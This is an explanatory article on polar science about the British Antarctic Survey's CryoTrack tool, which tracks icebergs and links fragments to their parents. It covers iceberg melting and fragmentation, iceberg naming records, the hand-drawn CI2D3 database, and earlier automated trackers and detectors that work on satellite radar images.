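# The British Antarctic Survey's AI tool for tracking icebergs

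## Why scientists want to know where icebergs break up and melt

On 5 February 2026 the British Antarctic Survey, the United Kingdom's polar research institute, announced an AI tool that follows drifting icebergs and links broken pieces to the iceberg they came from. According to AFP's *AI to track icebergs adrift at sea in boon for science* (2026), the Survey tested the tool on satellite observations of Greenland and expects it to improve climate predictions. *Icebergs, jigsaw puzzles, and genealogy* (Evans, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) had described the tool, CryoTrack, two weeks earlier in the journal *The Cryosphere*.

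### How icebergs form, drift and decay

Snow that falls on Antarctica and Greenland turns into ice under its own weight and flows slowly towards the coast. In many places the ice extends past the shoreline as a floating ice shelf or, where it is long and narrow, an ice tongue. Pieces eventually break off the front, a process called calving. Ice shelves often calve tabular icebergs, which are wide, flat-topped and a couple of hundred metres thick. The largest are tens of kilometres across. Arctic researchers call these icebergs ice islands.

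Winds, currents and the surrounding sea ice then move the iceberg, usually slowly. *Melting and fragmentation laws from the evolution of two large Southern Ocean icebergs* (Bouhier, Tournadre and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Antarctic iceberg B-17A moved at 2 to 12 centimetres a second, or roughly 2 to 10 kilometres a day, while it was within sea ice. Some icebergs stop altogether. A-23A calved from Antarctica's Filchner–Ronne Ice Shelf in 1986, ran aground in the Weddell Sea and broke free only in 2020, according to Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *Not all icebergs are equal* (2026). It disintegrated in the South Atlantic in early 2026, forty years after calving. Clark University's *Why do traveling icebergs speed up in warmer ocean waters?* (2026) puts its journey at 1,500 miles (2,400 kilometres).

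An iceberg loses ice by melting and by breaking into smaller icebergs, which is called fragmentation. Most melting happens at the base, where moving water brings heat to the ice. Fragmentation has several causes. Swell flexes the iceberg until it cracks at a weak spot. Waves also erode the sides at the waterline, so the ice above collapses and leaves a submerged foot. The foot's buoyancy then bends the edge upwards until it snaps. Old rifts can also open, and an iceberg may break apart very quickly in its final stage.

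Melting from below makes an iceberg thinner, while fragmentation reduces its area, and Bouhier and colleagues used this difference to measure the two separately. Satellite altimeters, which measure height, gave them the iceberg's freeboard (how far the ice stands above the water) and from that its thickness, T. Satellite photographs gave them its area, S. Added up day by day, the volume lost to basal melting is

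M = Σ S · dT

and the volume lost to breaking is

B = Σ T · dS

where dT and dS are the day's losses of thickness and area. Melting at the sides also shrinks the area and so ends up in B, but they judged it negligible beside breaking.

The larger iceberg, C-19A, held 880 cubic kilometres of ice when it entered the open sea in December 2007. Breaking accounted for 75% of the volume it lost after that, and basal melting for 25%. Two large break-ups reduced its area by 340 and 370 square kilometres. By contrast, melting accounted for more than 60% of the smaller B-17A's loss between January 2014 and March 2015, and breaking for about 30%. B-17A then shrank dramatically and collapsed.

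### How much fresh water icebergs carry

Icebergs are made of fresh water. Evans and colleagues, using several earlier estimates, say they account for roughly half of the fresh water that leaves the Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets. The rest leaves as liquid, mainly as meltwater from under the ice shelves in Antarctica and largely as runoff in Greenland.

In *Annual mass budget of Antarctic ice shelves from 1997 to 2021*, Davison, Hogg and colleagues (2023) calculated yearly budgets for 162 ice shelves. On average, the shelves lost 1,600 billion tonnes of ice a year to calving and 1,080 billion to melting from below, so icebergs made up 60% of the total. Calving varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 1,150 billion tonnes, because one giant iceberg can hold several hundred billion tonnes (C-19A began with about 900 billion). In almost half of the years, the shelves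 released more meltwater than ice. *Giant iceberg meltwater increases upper-ocean stratification and vertical mixing*, by Lucas, Brearley and colleagues, gives a lower figure for calving of 1,300 billion tonnes a year, or about half of Antarctica's discharge.

Davison and colleagues found no significant trend in calving for Antarctica as a whole between 1997 and 2021, although calving varied so much that a modest trend would be hard to detect. The evidence that calving is speeding up is therefore less clear than news reports suggest, such as AFP's report that scientists see Antarctica losing icebergs at an increasing rate.

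The sources of fresh water entering Greenland's fjords vary by region. Vries, van de Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal and interannual variability in freshwater sources for Greenland's fjords*, estimated that solid ice makes up 55% of this water in the south-east and 67% in the north-west. In the drier north, north-east and south-west, rain and melting snow on ice-free land supply 20 to 30% of the fresh water. The solid-ice figures include ice that melts at the submerged front of a glacier before it can calve, so icebergs carry a somewhat smaller share.

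### What the meltwater does to the sea

Fresh water is lighter than salt water. Meltwater that runs off the top of an iceberg tends to spread over the sea in a layer that hinders mixing with the water below. Meltwater from the base rises and drags deeper water up with it.

Lucas and colleagues observed both effects beside A-68A, the main remnant of a 5,800-square-kilometre iceberg that calved from the Larsen C Ice Shelf in 2017. In February 2021 a research ship released an underwater glider, a small diving robot, 23 kilometres from the ice. Close to the iceberg, the glider measured a cold, fresh surface layer about 9 metres deep. Further down, melting had worn away a layer of cold water left over from the winter, which normally separates the surface from the warmer, nutrient-rich water beneath. About 140 cubic metres of the water that had risen contained only one cubic metre of meltwater,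 so a modest amount of melting can move a large amount of seawater.

The rising water brings up nutrients such as iron, and the ice adds more from the rock dust it picked up on land. These nutrients feed phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the bottom of the marine food chain, which take up carbon and carry some of it into the deep ocean when they die and sink. Near A-68A, chlorophyll peaked about 36 hours after the iceberg had passed. Lucas and colleagues thought the iceberg was the likely cause but could not be certain, because blooms around South Georgia vary so much.

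Not every iceberg has this effect. Researchers from the British Antarctic Survey and Plymouth Marine Laboratory compared water samples from around A-23A and another giant iceberg, A-76A, which had calved from the same ice shelf 35 years later. They took the samples eleven months apart in 2023, as each iceberg drifted through Iceberg Alley, the route between the Weddell Sea and South Georgia. They found large blooms around A-76A but no measurable effect from A-23A. The researchers suspect that A-23A had already lost much of its nutrient-rich outer ice during its decades aground, when about a quarter of its area melted. If they are right, an iceberg's effect on the sea depends on its history as well as its size and origin.

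Evidence for larger areas comes from models. Merino, Le Sommer and colleagues (2016), in *Antarctic icebergs melt over the Southern Ocean*, added drifting icebergs to a model of the ocean and its sea ice. In the model, the meltwater increased the yearly average volume of sea ice by about 10% and cooled the sea surface over most of the Southern Ocean. Olivé Abelló (2025), in *Iceberg Grounding Enhances the Release of Freshwater on the Antarctic Continental Shelf*, points to projections that more iceberg melt could delay warming of the air in the Southern Hemisphere but also trap heat below the sea surface, where it would melt more of the ice sheet. Bouhier and colleagues noted that such models do not always agree about currents or sea ice, although they all give icebergs an important role.

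Where icebergs melt matters especially for ocean circulation. In a few regions of the North Atlantic, surface water becomes cold and dense enough to sink, which helps to drive the ocean's large-scale circulation. Fresh water hinders this sinking by making the surface water less dense. Vries and colleagues point out that fresh water from a Greenland fjord travels in currents along the coast and may end up in one of these regions, far from where it entered the sea. A figure for the total fresh water from Greenland is of limited use for working out how much reaches these regions.

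### Why the fragments matter

Evans and colleagues cite *Large icebergs characteristics from altimeter waveforms analysis* (Tournadre, Bouhier and colleagues, 2015) for an estimate of how tabular icebergs decay. Tournadre's team used the recorded tracks of large Southern Ocean icebergs to identify when a satellite altimeter had passed over one, and built a database of iceberg heights and lengths for 2002 to 2012. They estimated that breaking into smaller icebergs accounted for 80% of the total ice loss, and melting from below for 18%.

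These figures are averages for one unusual decade. After a burst of calving between 1997 and 2002, the large icebergs were losing about twice as much ice as calving supplied. Individual icebergs can differ from the average, as B-17A did for more than a year. But fragmentation accounted for well over half of the ice lost from the two giant icebergs, A-68A and C-19A, over the periods measured. For A-68A, Braakmann-Folgmann (2022) attributed 68% of the 802 billion tonnes lost to fragmentation and 32% to melting.

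Ice that breaks off an iceberg can drift elsewhere before it melts. An iceberg 20 kilometres long, 10 kilometres wide and 200 metres thick holds 20 × 10 × 0.2 = 40 cubic kilometres of ice. At 900 kilograms per cubic metre, which is about what the volume and mass of C-19A imply, it weighs 36 billion tonnes. If 18% melts from the underside, about 6.5 billion tonnes of fresh water enters the sea along the iceberg's own path. If 80% breaks off as fragments, about 29 billion tonnes melts wherever they drift. In that case, even a perfect record of the original iceberg's path would show where less than a fifth of the fresh water went. With A-68A's fragment share of 68%, the fragments would still carry away about 24 billion tonnes.

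In *Antarctic icebergs distributions 1992-2014*, Tournadre, Bouhier and colleagues (2016) found that small icebergs had drifted thousands of kilometres and spread across vast areas of the Southern Ocean that have no large ones. They concluded that small icebergs come mainly from the breaking of large ones, and that sea ice can trap the pieces and delay their melting. An ocean model that released all 36 billion tonnes along the parent iceberg's path could therefore get both the place and the date of melting wrong for most of the ice.

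Scientists also need to know where the ice came from. If a glacier speeds up and calves more ice, researchers have to know which of the icebergs melting in a distant sea began at that glacier before they can connect the change with fresher water there. Most of those icebergs will be fragments, possibly of pieces that had already broken off a larger iceberg.

### From a radar image to a family tree

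Only satellites can cover enough ocean to show where icebergs break up and melt, but ordinary satellite photographs require daylight and a reasonably clear sky. Bouhier and colleagues selected more than 1,500 photographs to follow two icebergs and based their final analysis on 789.

Satellites with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) don't need daylight or clear skies. They send out microwave pulses, which pass through cloud, and record the echoes. Combining echoes from many points along the orbit produces a much sharper picture than the satellite's small antenna could otherwise achieve. The brightness of each spot in the image shows how strongly the surface there reflected the pulse back to the satellite. Calm water deflects most of the pulse away and looks dark, whereas icebergs usually look bright. However, wind-roughened water and sea ice can also look bright, and a wet, melting surface can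 make an iceberg look dark.

The image shows the iceberg's shape and area from above, but researchers need altimeters or another source for its thickness. The European radar satellite Sentinel-1 also covers a given stretch of sea only from time to time, because it orbits at about 700 kilometres and scans strips between 80 and 410 kilometres wide (Kubny, 2026, *AI Tracks the Life Cycle of Icebergs*). The analysts who drew the Greenland outlines that Evans and colleagues used aimed for one view of each place every two weeks, and an iceberg can move hundreds of kilometres between views.

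Using such images to work out what happens to the 29 billion tonnes takes three kinds of work. One is detection, which means finding the icebergs in an image and outlining them. AI already does some of this well. ESA's *AI maps icebergs 10 000 times faster than humans* describes a program that maps a giant Antarctic iceberg in a hundredth of a second. The Australian Antarctic Program Partnership's *Picket fence effect* (September 2026) presented a map of grounded icebergs around the whole continent, which an AI tool had found in radar images. Maps like these show where icebergs are, but not whether an outline in this month's image belongs to the same iceberg as an outline in last month's.

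People, as well as programs, make mistakes when tracking icebergs. Bouhier and colleagues checked the two standard databases of Antarctic icebergs against their photographs and found that both regularly tracked the wrong iceberg in crowded water, especially after B-17A reached Iceberg Alley, or lost track of icebergs that had become small.

Icebergs are also hard to track when they break up. A radar image might show one large iceberg, and another image of the same area two weeks later might show three smaller ones. Detection gives the outlines of all four, but a tracker that searches for the same shape finds no match, so it ends one path and starts three new ones. To reconstruct the lineage, a person or a program has to work out, for example, that two of the smaller icebergs are fragments, or "children", of the large one, while the third drifted in from elsewhere. This has to be repeated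 whenever a child breaks up, so that every fragment can be traced back through its parents to the first iceberg observed.

CryoTrack tracks icebergs and reconstructs their lineages, but it does not detect them. It starts from outlines that a person or a program has already drawn, and does not use the radar image itself.

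## Tracking icebergs by hand, from the first named icebergs to 2018

For decades before programs like CryoTrack existed, people tracked icebergs by comparing each new satellite image with earlier ones and deciding by eye which iceberg was which. The US National Ice Center, which the Navy, the Coast Guard and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration run together, has tracked Antarctic icebergs this way since 1978. Its analysts named A-23A, C-19A and the other giant icebergs.

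### How Antarctic icebergs get their names

A name starts with a letter for the quarter of Antarctica where the analysts first saw the iceberg. According to the U.S. National Ice Center's *Antarctic Iceberg Naming and Tracking Information*, sector A runs from 0° to 90° W, B from 90° W to 180°, C from 180° to 90° E, and D from 90° E to 0°. A serial number follows, so C-19 was the nineteenth iceberg the Center tracked from sector C. A piece that breaks off a named iceberg keeps the name and gets the next unused letter as a suffix.

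D-15C is a recent example. The original D-15 calved from the West Ice Shelf and was once the largest iceberg in the world. In February 2026 Jan Lieser of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology noticed that a piece had broken off D-15B, and an analyst at the Center confirmed it in a Sentinel-1 radar image. The piece was 14 nautical miles long and 7 wide (26 by 13 kilometres), according to *Iceberg D-15C Has Calved from Iceberg D-15B* (Doris, 2026). It was named D-15C because the letters A and B were already taken.

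The name D-15C shows that the ice originally came from D-15, but not that its parent was D-15B. Someone with only the list of names could just as easily take it for a piece of D-15A. Because a name identifies the original iceberg but not the ones in between, researchers have to look those up in the announcements.

The record also leaves out smaller icebergs. The Center originally tracked icebergs that were at least 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) long. When satellite images improved, it added area as an alternative criterion. Icebergs now qualify if they are at least 10 nautical miles long or have an area of at least 20 square nautical miles (about 69 square kilometres), according to the U.S. National Ice Center's *Antarctic Iceberg Data*. The U.S. National Ice Center's *Antarctic Iceberg Report* (2026) for 8 May lists 32 icebergs, half of them with a suffix. Six qualify by area alone.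 One of these, D-15D, is only 8 nautical miles long and has an area of 20.5 square nautical miles, so a slightly smaller piece would not have been named. C-39 was still on the list although it was below both limits.

When an iceberg breaks up, all of its ice can drop out of this record before any has melted. A tabular iceberg 20 kilometres long and 10 wide has an area of 200 square kilometres and qualifies easily. If it breaks into three equal blocks, each has an area of about 67 square kilometres and measures 12 kilometres from corner to corner, so none of them qualifies.

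### Daily positions from a radar built to measure wind

The Center publishes one position a week for each iceberg. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah obtained more frequent positions from scatterometers, which are satellite radars designed to measure wind at sea from the echo off roughened water. These radars also detect icebergs, because the pulse scatters off the many layers of snow and ice inside them.

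Scatterometer images are coarser than those from synthetic aperture radar. On the older satellites, a single measurement covered an area 25 or 50 kilometres across. The researchers combined overlapping measurements from several passes into a finer picture, with pixels between 2.2 and 8.9 kilometres wide. An analyst then searched the picture for bright patches and compared them with earlier iceberg positions and the Center's reports. After finding an iceberg, the analyst tracked it back to when it calved and forward to when it broke up.

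Budge and Long (2018) merged these positions with the Center's in *A Comprehensive Database for Antarctic Iceberg Tracking Using Scatterometer Data*. The combined record has three months of scatterometer data from the Seasat satellite in 1978, then none until 1992. At first the satellites supplied a complete picture of Antarctica only every six days, but the QuikSCAT satellite made daily pictures possible in 1999. For days without a measurement, Budge and Long estimated the position from a smooth curve through the known points, but left gaps of more than two weeks empty. The latest full version available for download from *The Antarctic Iceberg Tracking Database* (Budge, Vorwaller and colleagues) ends in August 2023.

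Budge and Long also wrote a program that outlined each bright patch and estimated its area. They compared 15,000 of these estimates with the Center's figures. The average difference was 20%, but more than 80% of the estimates differed by less than that. Small icebergs raised the average because one misclassified pixel changes their area by a large percentage. The Center's figures were also rough, because it had rounded lengths to the nearest 5 kilometres.

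Tracking by hand is good enough to show where large icebergs go. About 90% of them drifted anticlockwise along the Antarctic coast and passed through the Weddell Sea. They moved an average of 5.0 kilometres a day in open ocean and 4.8 in sea ice, but only 1.5 near land, where many were aground or dragging along the seabed. A sudden drop in an iceberg's area can also show when it broke up.

The database is much less useful for finding out what happened to the pieces. An iceberg of 69 square kilometres, just large enough to be named, covers about 14 pixels in the sharpest pictures and less than one in the coarsest. The pictures don't show the details of its edge, and a fragment of a few square kilometres is at best a single bright pixel. In summer even a large iceberg can fade from view when its surface melts. Each iceberg has a separate file of positions and sizes, and the only sign that it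 broke off another iceberg is the suffix in its name. Icebergs that the university's researchers found themselves and the Center never named have no such suffix.

Brigham Young University's *Current Antarctic large iceberg positions derived from ASCAT and OSCAT-2* warns ships' crews about the same gap. Its list, last revised in November 2026, cannot include every dangerous iceberg, and the large icebergs on it shed smaller ones that are serious hazards.

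### The Petermann ice islands

A much more detailed record came from the Arctic. Petermann Glacier in north-west Greenland ends in a long floating ice tongue, which calved large ice islands in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The largest island from each year measured 30, 293 and 137 square kilometres, respectively. The islands broke into hundreds of pieces, which drifted through Nares Strait and Baffin Bay into the Labrador Sea, where they could endanger ships and offshore oil and gas platforms.

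The Canadian Ice Service already had thousands of radar images of these waters, because it uses them to monitor sea ice. Together with Carleton University in Ottawa, it searched this archive for ice islands and built a database of them. *The Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database* (Crawford, Crocker and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Operators had drawn 25,364 outlines by hand by the time of CI2D3's first public version later that year, according to *Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database Documentation* (Crawford, Desjardins and colleagues, 2018).

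| Origin of the ice | Total area calved (km²) | Outlines | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petermann, 2008 | 36.7 | 332 | July 2008 to July 2009 |
| Petermann, 2010 | 301.8 | 9,658 | August 2010 to December 2013 |
| Petermann, 2011 | 4.4 | 502 | August 2011 to October 2012 |
| Petermann, 2012 | 150.4 | 7,263 | July 2012 to December 2013 |
| Petermann, 2013 | 0.9 | 30 | August 2013 |
| Ryder, Steensby, C.H. Ostenfeld and unidentified sources in north Greenland | not known | 7,573 | August 2011 to December 2013 |

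Nobody had reported the 2011 calvings before. The ice islands from the other glaciers were often already afloat when the operators first outlined them. The team followed these islands less closely and checked on them only once a month in winter, when sea ice held them in their fjords.

Petermann has continued to calve since the record ended. It lost 76.4 square kilometres on 4 August 2026, its largest loss since 2012, and researchers expect two more ice islands of similar size, according to the University of Ottawa's *Greenland glacier break creates new ice island* (2026).

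### Drawing the outlines

Nearly all the images came from the Canadian satellites RADARSAT-1 and RADARSAT-2, with 129 from Europe's Envisat. Most covered a strip 500 kilometres wide and showed details down to about 100 metres. The team met its target of one observation every two weeks for the vast majority of the Petermann ice islands. Those from 2010 drifted an average of 8.1 kilometres a day, or about 113 kilometres in two weeks.

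Operators followed each ice island at least until its area fell below 0.25 square kilometres. An iceberg of that size is about 500 metres across, only five times as wide as the smallest detail in a typical image. They followed many further, and the smallest was about 0.1 square kilometres, according to Evans and colleagues. The normal cut-off is about 270 times smaller than the minimum area for naming an Antarctic iceberg. The low cut-off matters because small icebergs are so numerous. In an Antarctic survey cited by Crawford and colleagues, 77% of the tabular icebergs were smaller than one square kilometre.

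The operators drew an ice island from scratch only when they first saw it. For the next image, they copied the old outline, moved and turned it until it fitted, and trimmed it where they were confident that ice had broken off. Redrawing the outline each time would have made the iceberg seem to shrink and grow, because the same iceberg can look slightly larger or smaller when the satellite views it from a different angle.

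To measure the remaining error, five people trimmed outlines for the same four pairs of images. The areas they outlined differed by 6.2% on average. When the database's regular operators repeated their own work on other days, the areas differed by 2.5%. Outlines drawn from scratch varied more, by 8.4% between people and 5.3% when the same person repeated the work.

Copying the outlines made the areas more reliable, but it also left any ice island that lost no ice with an almost identical outline on every date. These outlines should be easier to match for a tracking program that compares shapes than outlines drawn afresh from each image, which is how most detection programs would produce them.

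### Choosing the parents

Each outline in the database has its own identifier and the identifier of the outline before it. The earlier outline shows the same ice island if it has only drifted, or is the last outline of its parent if it has just broken off. A researcher can follow these identifiers backwards to trace a fragment through every earlier break to the glacier.

The Water and Ice Research Lab at Carleton gives the 2010 ice island as an example. On 9 September 2010 it had an area of 248 square kilometres when it hit Joe Island, in the channel outside Petermann's fjord, and split in two. The database links both pieces, of 158 and 85 square kilometres, to their parent. A month later the larger one broke into pieces of 85, 33 and 11 square kilometres. The last two would probably have been too small for a name in Antarctica. (In the summer of 2026 another Petermann ice island drifted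 into Joe Island, but it stayed largely whole, as the title of NASA's *Ice Island Survives Run-In With Joe Island* (2026) suggests.)

Most cases were less obvious, because weeks could pass between images and several ice islands might be nearby. The operator looked for a possible parent close enough to have produced the fragment, and checked whether their shapes fitted together. Surface patterns and texture gave further clues. For example, some ice islands have a ribbed surface, depending on where they come from.

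The team also organised the work to give operators as much information as possible. One operator followed all the ice from a given calving. The team had first considered giving each operator a region, but an ice island could then cross into a neighbour's region without the neighbour finding it. Operators usually assigned parents only after outlining the next month's ice islands too, because later images often made it clearer what had happened.

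They graded each parent link as very certain, fairly certain or uncertain. When they could not work out where an ice island had come from, they recorded it as an "orphan". Many orphans had drifted for some time after breaking off before showing any recognisable features in the radar images.

### Why the record could serve as an answer key

Researchers need many icebergs whose parents are already known to test a program that reconstructs lineages. Evans and colleagues chose CI2D3 because they knew of no other database with comprehensive lineages for such small icebergs. The Antarctic records have names and positions, but researchers could not use them to check whether a program had linked a small fragment to the right parent.

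Unlike CryoTrack, the operators could also see the surface of the ice in images, which gave them a chance to notice when a good fit in shape and distance was a coincidence. They still used shape and distance, so a program that uses the same clues can agree with them even where they were wrong, though this would be more likely if they had used those clues alone.

Nobody knows how often the operators chose the wrong parent. The tests with five people measured how well they agreed about area, not parentage. During peer review, a referee asked whether choosing parents by hand brought "severe uncertainties". Evans and colleagues accepted some uncertainty, but replied that human judgement was the only workable way to produce such data for so many icebergs. CryoTrack's scores therefore measure how closely its choices match the operators', which is not quite the same as how often it is right.

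The end of a path in the database also doesn't necessarily mean that the ice island melted. It may have become too small to follow, or it may still have been drifting when the record stopped in December 2013.

Evans and colleagues found at least one mistake. The database did not link two nearby outlines with almost identical shapes, which they think show the same iceberg. They believe such errors are rare, but when one occurs, a program that makes the correct link gets a lower score.

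## Automatic detection and tracking, 2005 to 2023

Drawing outlines by hand worked for the few Greenland glaciers in the Canadian database, but nobody could do the same for all the icebergs around Antarctica. Researchers had begun to automate the work years before that database appeared. By 2023 their programs could follow hundreds of icebergs and find thousands in a single image, but none of the programs could match a fragment to the iceberg it broke from.

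### The first tracker

*Computer-based identification and tracking of Antarctic icebergs in SAR images* (Silva and Bigg, 2005) described a program that found icebergs in radar images and matched them from one image to the next. Earlier detection programs used pixels about 100 metres wide, which blurred the outline of any iceberg shorter than about a kilometre. Silva and Bigg used 25-metre pixels, so icebergs as short as 200 metres kept a recognisable shape.

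The program divided each image into patches along lines where the brightness changed sharply. It kept the patches whose brightness, area and proportions fell within the range of icebergs that a person had outlined in one of the images. Rough sea ice often passed this test, so an operator had to delete the false alarms.

To track the icebergs, the program looked for icebergs of similar size in two images and compared their shapes. It measured the distance from each iceberg's centre to its edge in 72 directions, one every five degrees. Because an iceberg can turn as it drifts, the program rotated one set of distances against the other until they matched as closely as possible. It accepted the most similar pair, removed both icebergs from the list and moved on to the next most similar pair. An operator then checked the matches.

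Silva and Bigg tested the program on three images of the eastern Weddell Sea coast near Kapp Norvegia, taken in July 1992. Of the 172 icebergs that a person had outlined, the program outlined 104 correctly and missed 53 altogether. It also raised 255 false alarms. In the tracking test, it found 32 of the 46 matches that a person had made between images, and proposed 11 wrong ones. This was an easy test because most of the matched icebergs were aground and had not turned.

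### Hundreds of icebergs in the Weddell Sea

The next big step was to replace fixed rules for recognising icebergs with machine learning. In 2019 Barbat, Wesche and two colleagues presented a detector trained on a small number of labelled examples. It used random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees to classify a patch of an image as iceberg or not. They reported an accuracy of 97.5%.

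Barbat, Rackow, Wesche, Hellmer and Mata then added a tracker, which they described in *Automated iceberg tracking with a machine learning approach applied to SAR imagery* (2021). They applied it to 1,213 images of the Weddell Sea that the European satellite Envisat took between 2002 and 2011.

Like Silva and Bigg's program, the tracker measured distances from an iceberg's centre to its edge, but in 360 directions. It sorted the distances by length so that the list stayed the same if the iceberg rotated. Sorting is quick, but it discards the order of the distances around the edge, so icebergs with different shapes can have similar lists. The tracker accepted a match if the similarity was at least 80%.

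It followed 414 icebergs with areas between 3.4 and 3,612 square kilometres. The smallest had about a twentieth of the minimum area for a named Antarctic iceberg. Most drifted west around the continent, some for more than 2,600 kilometres. Their average speed was 3.6 kilometres a day, but speeds varied widely.

On average the icebergs lost about 0.13% of their area a day, which adds up to about 37% a year. Barbat, Wesche and colleagues estimated the total loss at 683 billion tonnes of ice a year. That total includes both ice that melted and pieces that broke off and drifted away as new icebergs, because the tracker could not separate the two.

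The tracker failed mainly when an iceberg fragmented or melted heavily, as Barbat's team observed and Evans and colleagues later noted in the CryoTrack paper. These failures may also have distorted the estimate of ice loss, because the tracker measured loss by comparing the areas of matched outlines. Whenever it failed to match an iceberg that had just lost a large piece, it left that loss out.

Researchers later applied the method to 450 icebergs in the north-western Weddell Sea, and their results give some support to this suspicion. When they raised the required similarity from 80% to 95% for icebergs smaller than 3.4 square kilometres, the tracks became shorter and the measured rate of loss fell. They also checked the tracks by eye and found that 76% were correct for icebergs above 3.4 square kilometres, but only 57% for smaller ones. They removed the wrong tracks before calculating their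 results.

### Following B43 for three years

Barbat's team had to download and store all its images. Koo, Xie and colleagues avoided this in *Semi-automated tracking of iceberg B43 using Sentinel-1 SAR images* (2021) by using Google Earth Engine, which processes satellite images on Google's computers. They followed a single iceberg, B43, which calved from the ice shelf of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica in April 2017. It had an area of more than 100 square kilometres and broke up in the Ross Sea in March 2020.

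They began by outlining B43 by hand in one image. The program measured how far each pixel inside this reference outline was from the iceberg's centre, and counted the pixels in each band of distance. It then looked for icebergs within 25 kilometres in the next day's image, and widened the search by another 25 kilometres for every day without one. For each candidate, it calculated the similarity

r = 1 − Σ |N(i) − N_ref(i)| / Σ N_ref(i)

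where N(i) is the number of the candidate's pixels in distance band i, and N_ref(i) is the number for the reference outline. An identical iceberg scores 100%. The program chose the candidate with the highest score, provided that it was above 80%.

The resulting track agreed well with the National Ice Center's weekly positions. Tracking B43 took 433 images, and a person had to intervene 43 times. In 40 cases the person had to find the next usable image, usually after a gap of more than five days. In the other three, in March 2018, March 2019 and January 2020, B43 had lost a large piece and no longer resembled the reference, so someone had to draw a new one. B43 was fairly easy to track because its shape was distinctive among the icebergs around it.

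Two years later the group extended its work from one iceberg to many. *Automated detection and tracking of medium-large icebergs from Sentinel-1 imagery* (Koo, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used similar measures of shape to track the icebergs its program detected. Evans and colleagues noted that the paper did not evaluate the tracking in depth.

### Why a tracker loses an iceberg that splits in two

The formula for B43 shows why a large break defeats this kind of tracker. Suppose an iceberg 20 kilometres long and 10 wide breaks across the middle into two square blocks. In an image with 40-metre pixels, the original iceberg covers 125,000 pixels and each block covers 62,500. The differences between a block's pixel counts and the reference counts must therefore add up to at least 62,500. The similarity can't be higher than

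1 − 62,500 / 125,000 = 50%

which is well below the required 80%. The tracker rejects both blocks and goes on searching for an iceberg that no longer exists.

After any break, a piece with 60% of the original area can likewise score at most 60%, whatever its shape. Trackers that measure from the centre to the edge have a similar problem. In the original iceberg, these distances range from 5 kilometres at the middle of a long side to 11.2 at a corner. In each block they range only from 5 to 7.1 kilometres, because the centre has moved and the far corners have gone.

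Lowering the threshold to 50% would not solve the problem. Many unrelated icebergs could then qualify, and a tracker that chooses one best match would follow only one of the two blocks. Smaller breaks cause a different error. If the iceberg loses only 10 of its 200 square kilometres, the remainder can score up to 95%, so the tracker keeps following it without recording the break or linking the lost piece to its parent.

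The edge of the ice is a better clue, because 30 kilometres of each block's 40-kilometre perimeter were already part of the original iceberg's edge. Only the 10 kilometres along the break are new. A program that compares stretches of edge could still find a resemblance between each block and the original iceberg, and CryoTrack later used this resemblance to link them.

### Matching parts of the outline

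Lotte de Boer's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A New Method for Iceberg Tracking Using Contour Matching* (2023), also compared stretches of edge, mainly to deal with icebergs that were only partly visible. A very large iceberg often extends beyond the satellite image. The visible part then has a different centre from the whole iceberg, which changes all the distances that the earlier trackers relied on.

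De Boer's program first discarded unlikely candidates, keeping only icebergs whose area was between 0.4 and 2.5 times that of the reference and whose solidity differed from the reference's by no more than 0.05. Solidity is the area of a shape divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. It is close to 1 for a smooth oval and much lower for a shape with deep bays.

The program then calculated how sharply the outline bends at each point. If x and y are the coordinates of a point moving along the outline, the curvature is

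k = (x′y″ − y′x″) / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2)

where one prime marks the rate of change along the outline and two primes mark the rate at which that rate changes. A straight edge has a curvature of zero and a sharp corner has a high one. The program cut the outline into segments at the sharpest bends and compared each segment with those of the reference.

Melting and image errors can stretch or shorten parts of an edge, so de Boer used dynamic time warping, a technique that stretches and compresses two curves locally to find their best fit. De Boer then selected the candidate with the most matching segments. The idea of comparing curvature came partly from work on reassembling broken pottery.

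De Boer tracked 15 icebergs in and around the Weddell Sea for a year each, and compared the results with those of an adapted version of Koo's method. The main measure was recall, the share of images in which the program chose the right iceberg, counting only images where at least 40% of it was visible. For icebergs between 16 and 560 square kilometres, recall ranged from 0.24 to 0.88. The largest, at about 5,600 square kilometres, was often only partly visible and had a recall of about 0.4.

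Both methods did poorly with icebergs smaller than 10 square kilometres, because there were so many similar ones nearby. They performed about equally well between 10 and 1,000 square kilometres, and de Boer's method did better above that. Comparing edges contributed less to the matching than the thesis title suggests, because in 74% of the correct matches the limits on area and solidity had already eliminated every other candidate.

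The program also searched for only one iceberg at a time and chose a single match in each image. When wear or a break had changed the iceberg too much, de Boer had to supply a new reference outline. The program could recognise an incomplete iceberg by comparing parts of its edge, but it did not assign several fragments to one parent.

### The British Antarctic Survey's detector

A tracker also needs iceberg outlines, but the number of images makes it hard to involve an operator in drawing them. One collection contains 69,586 Sentinel-1 images of the Antarctic coast from 2014 to 2020. Silva and Bigg's detection step, which involved an operator, took about 15 minutes per image. At that speed, processing the collection would take about 17,400 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

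*Unsupervised machine learning detection of iceberg populations within sea ice* (Evans, Faul and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector the researchers built for the British Antarctic Survey that needs no operator or labelled examples. It sorts the pixels of each new image into groups, rather than learning from earlier images what an iceberg looks like. This makes it less sensitive to changes in brightness between images.

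The detector uses Sentinel-1 images that record two kinds of echo for each pixel, one polarised the same way as the outgoing pulse and one polarised at right angles to it. It combines the two into a single brightness value and samples about one pixel in a thousand. A statistical method, the Dirichlet process mixture model, then describes the sample as overlapping bell curves, each representing a group of pixels with similar brightness. The method estimates the number of groups from the data, up to a limit of five.

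The detector treats the brightest group as iceberg. It sets aside the pixels that clearly belong to a group and repeats the process with the rest. The remaining pixels are harder to classify each round, until the detector starts to put bright sea ice in the iceberg group.

The detector uses solidity, the same measure of shape that de Boer used, to determine when to stop. Icebergs tend to be compact with clean edges, whereas patches of bright sea ice are ragged. After each round, the detector joins neighbouring iceberg pixels into objects and checks how their solidities are distributed. As long as the outlines are improving, most solidities are high. When ragged objects start to multiply and this pattern weakens, the detector goes back to the previous round.

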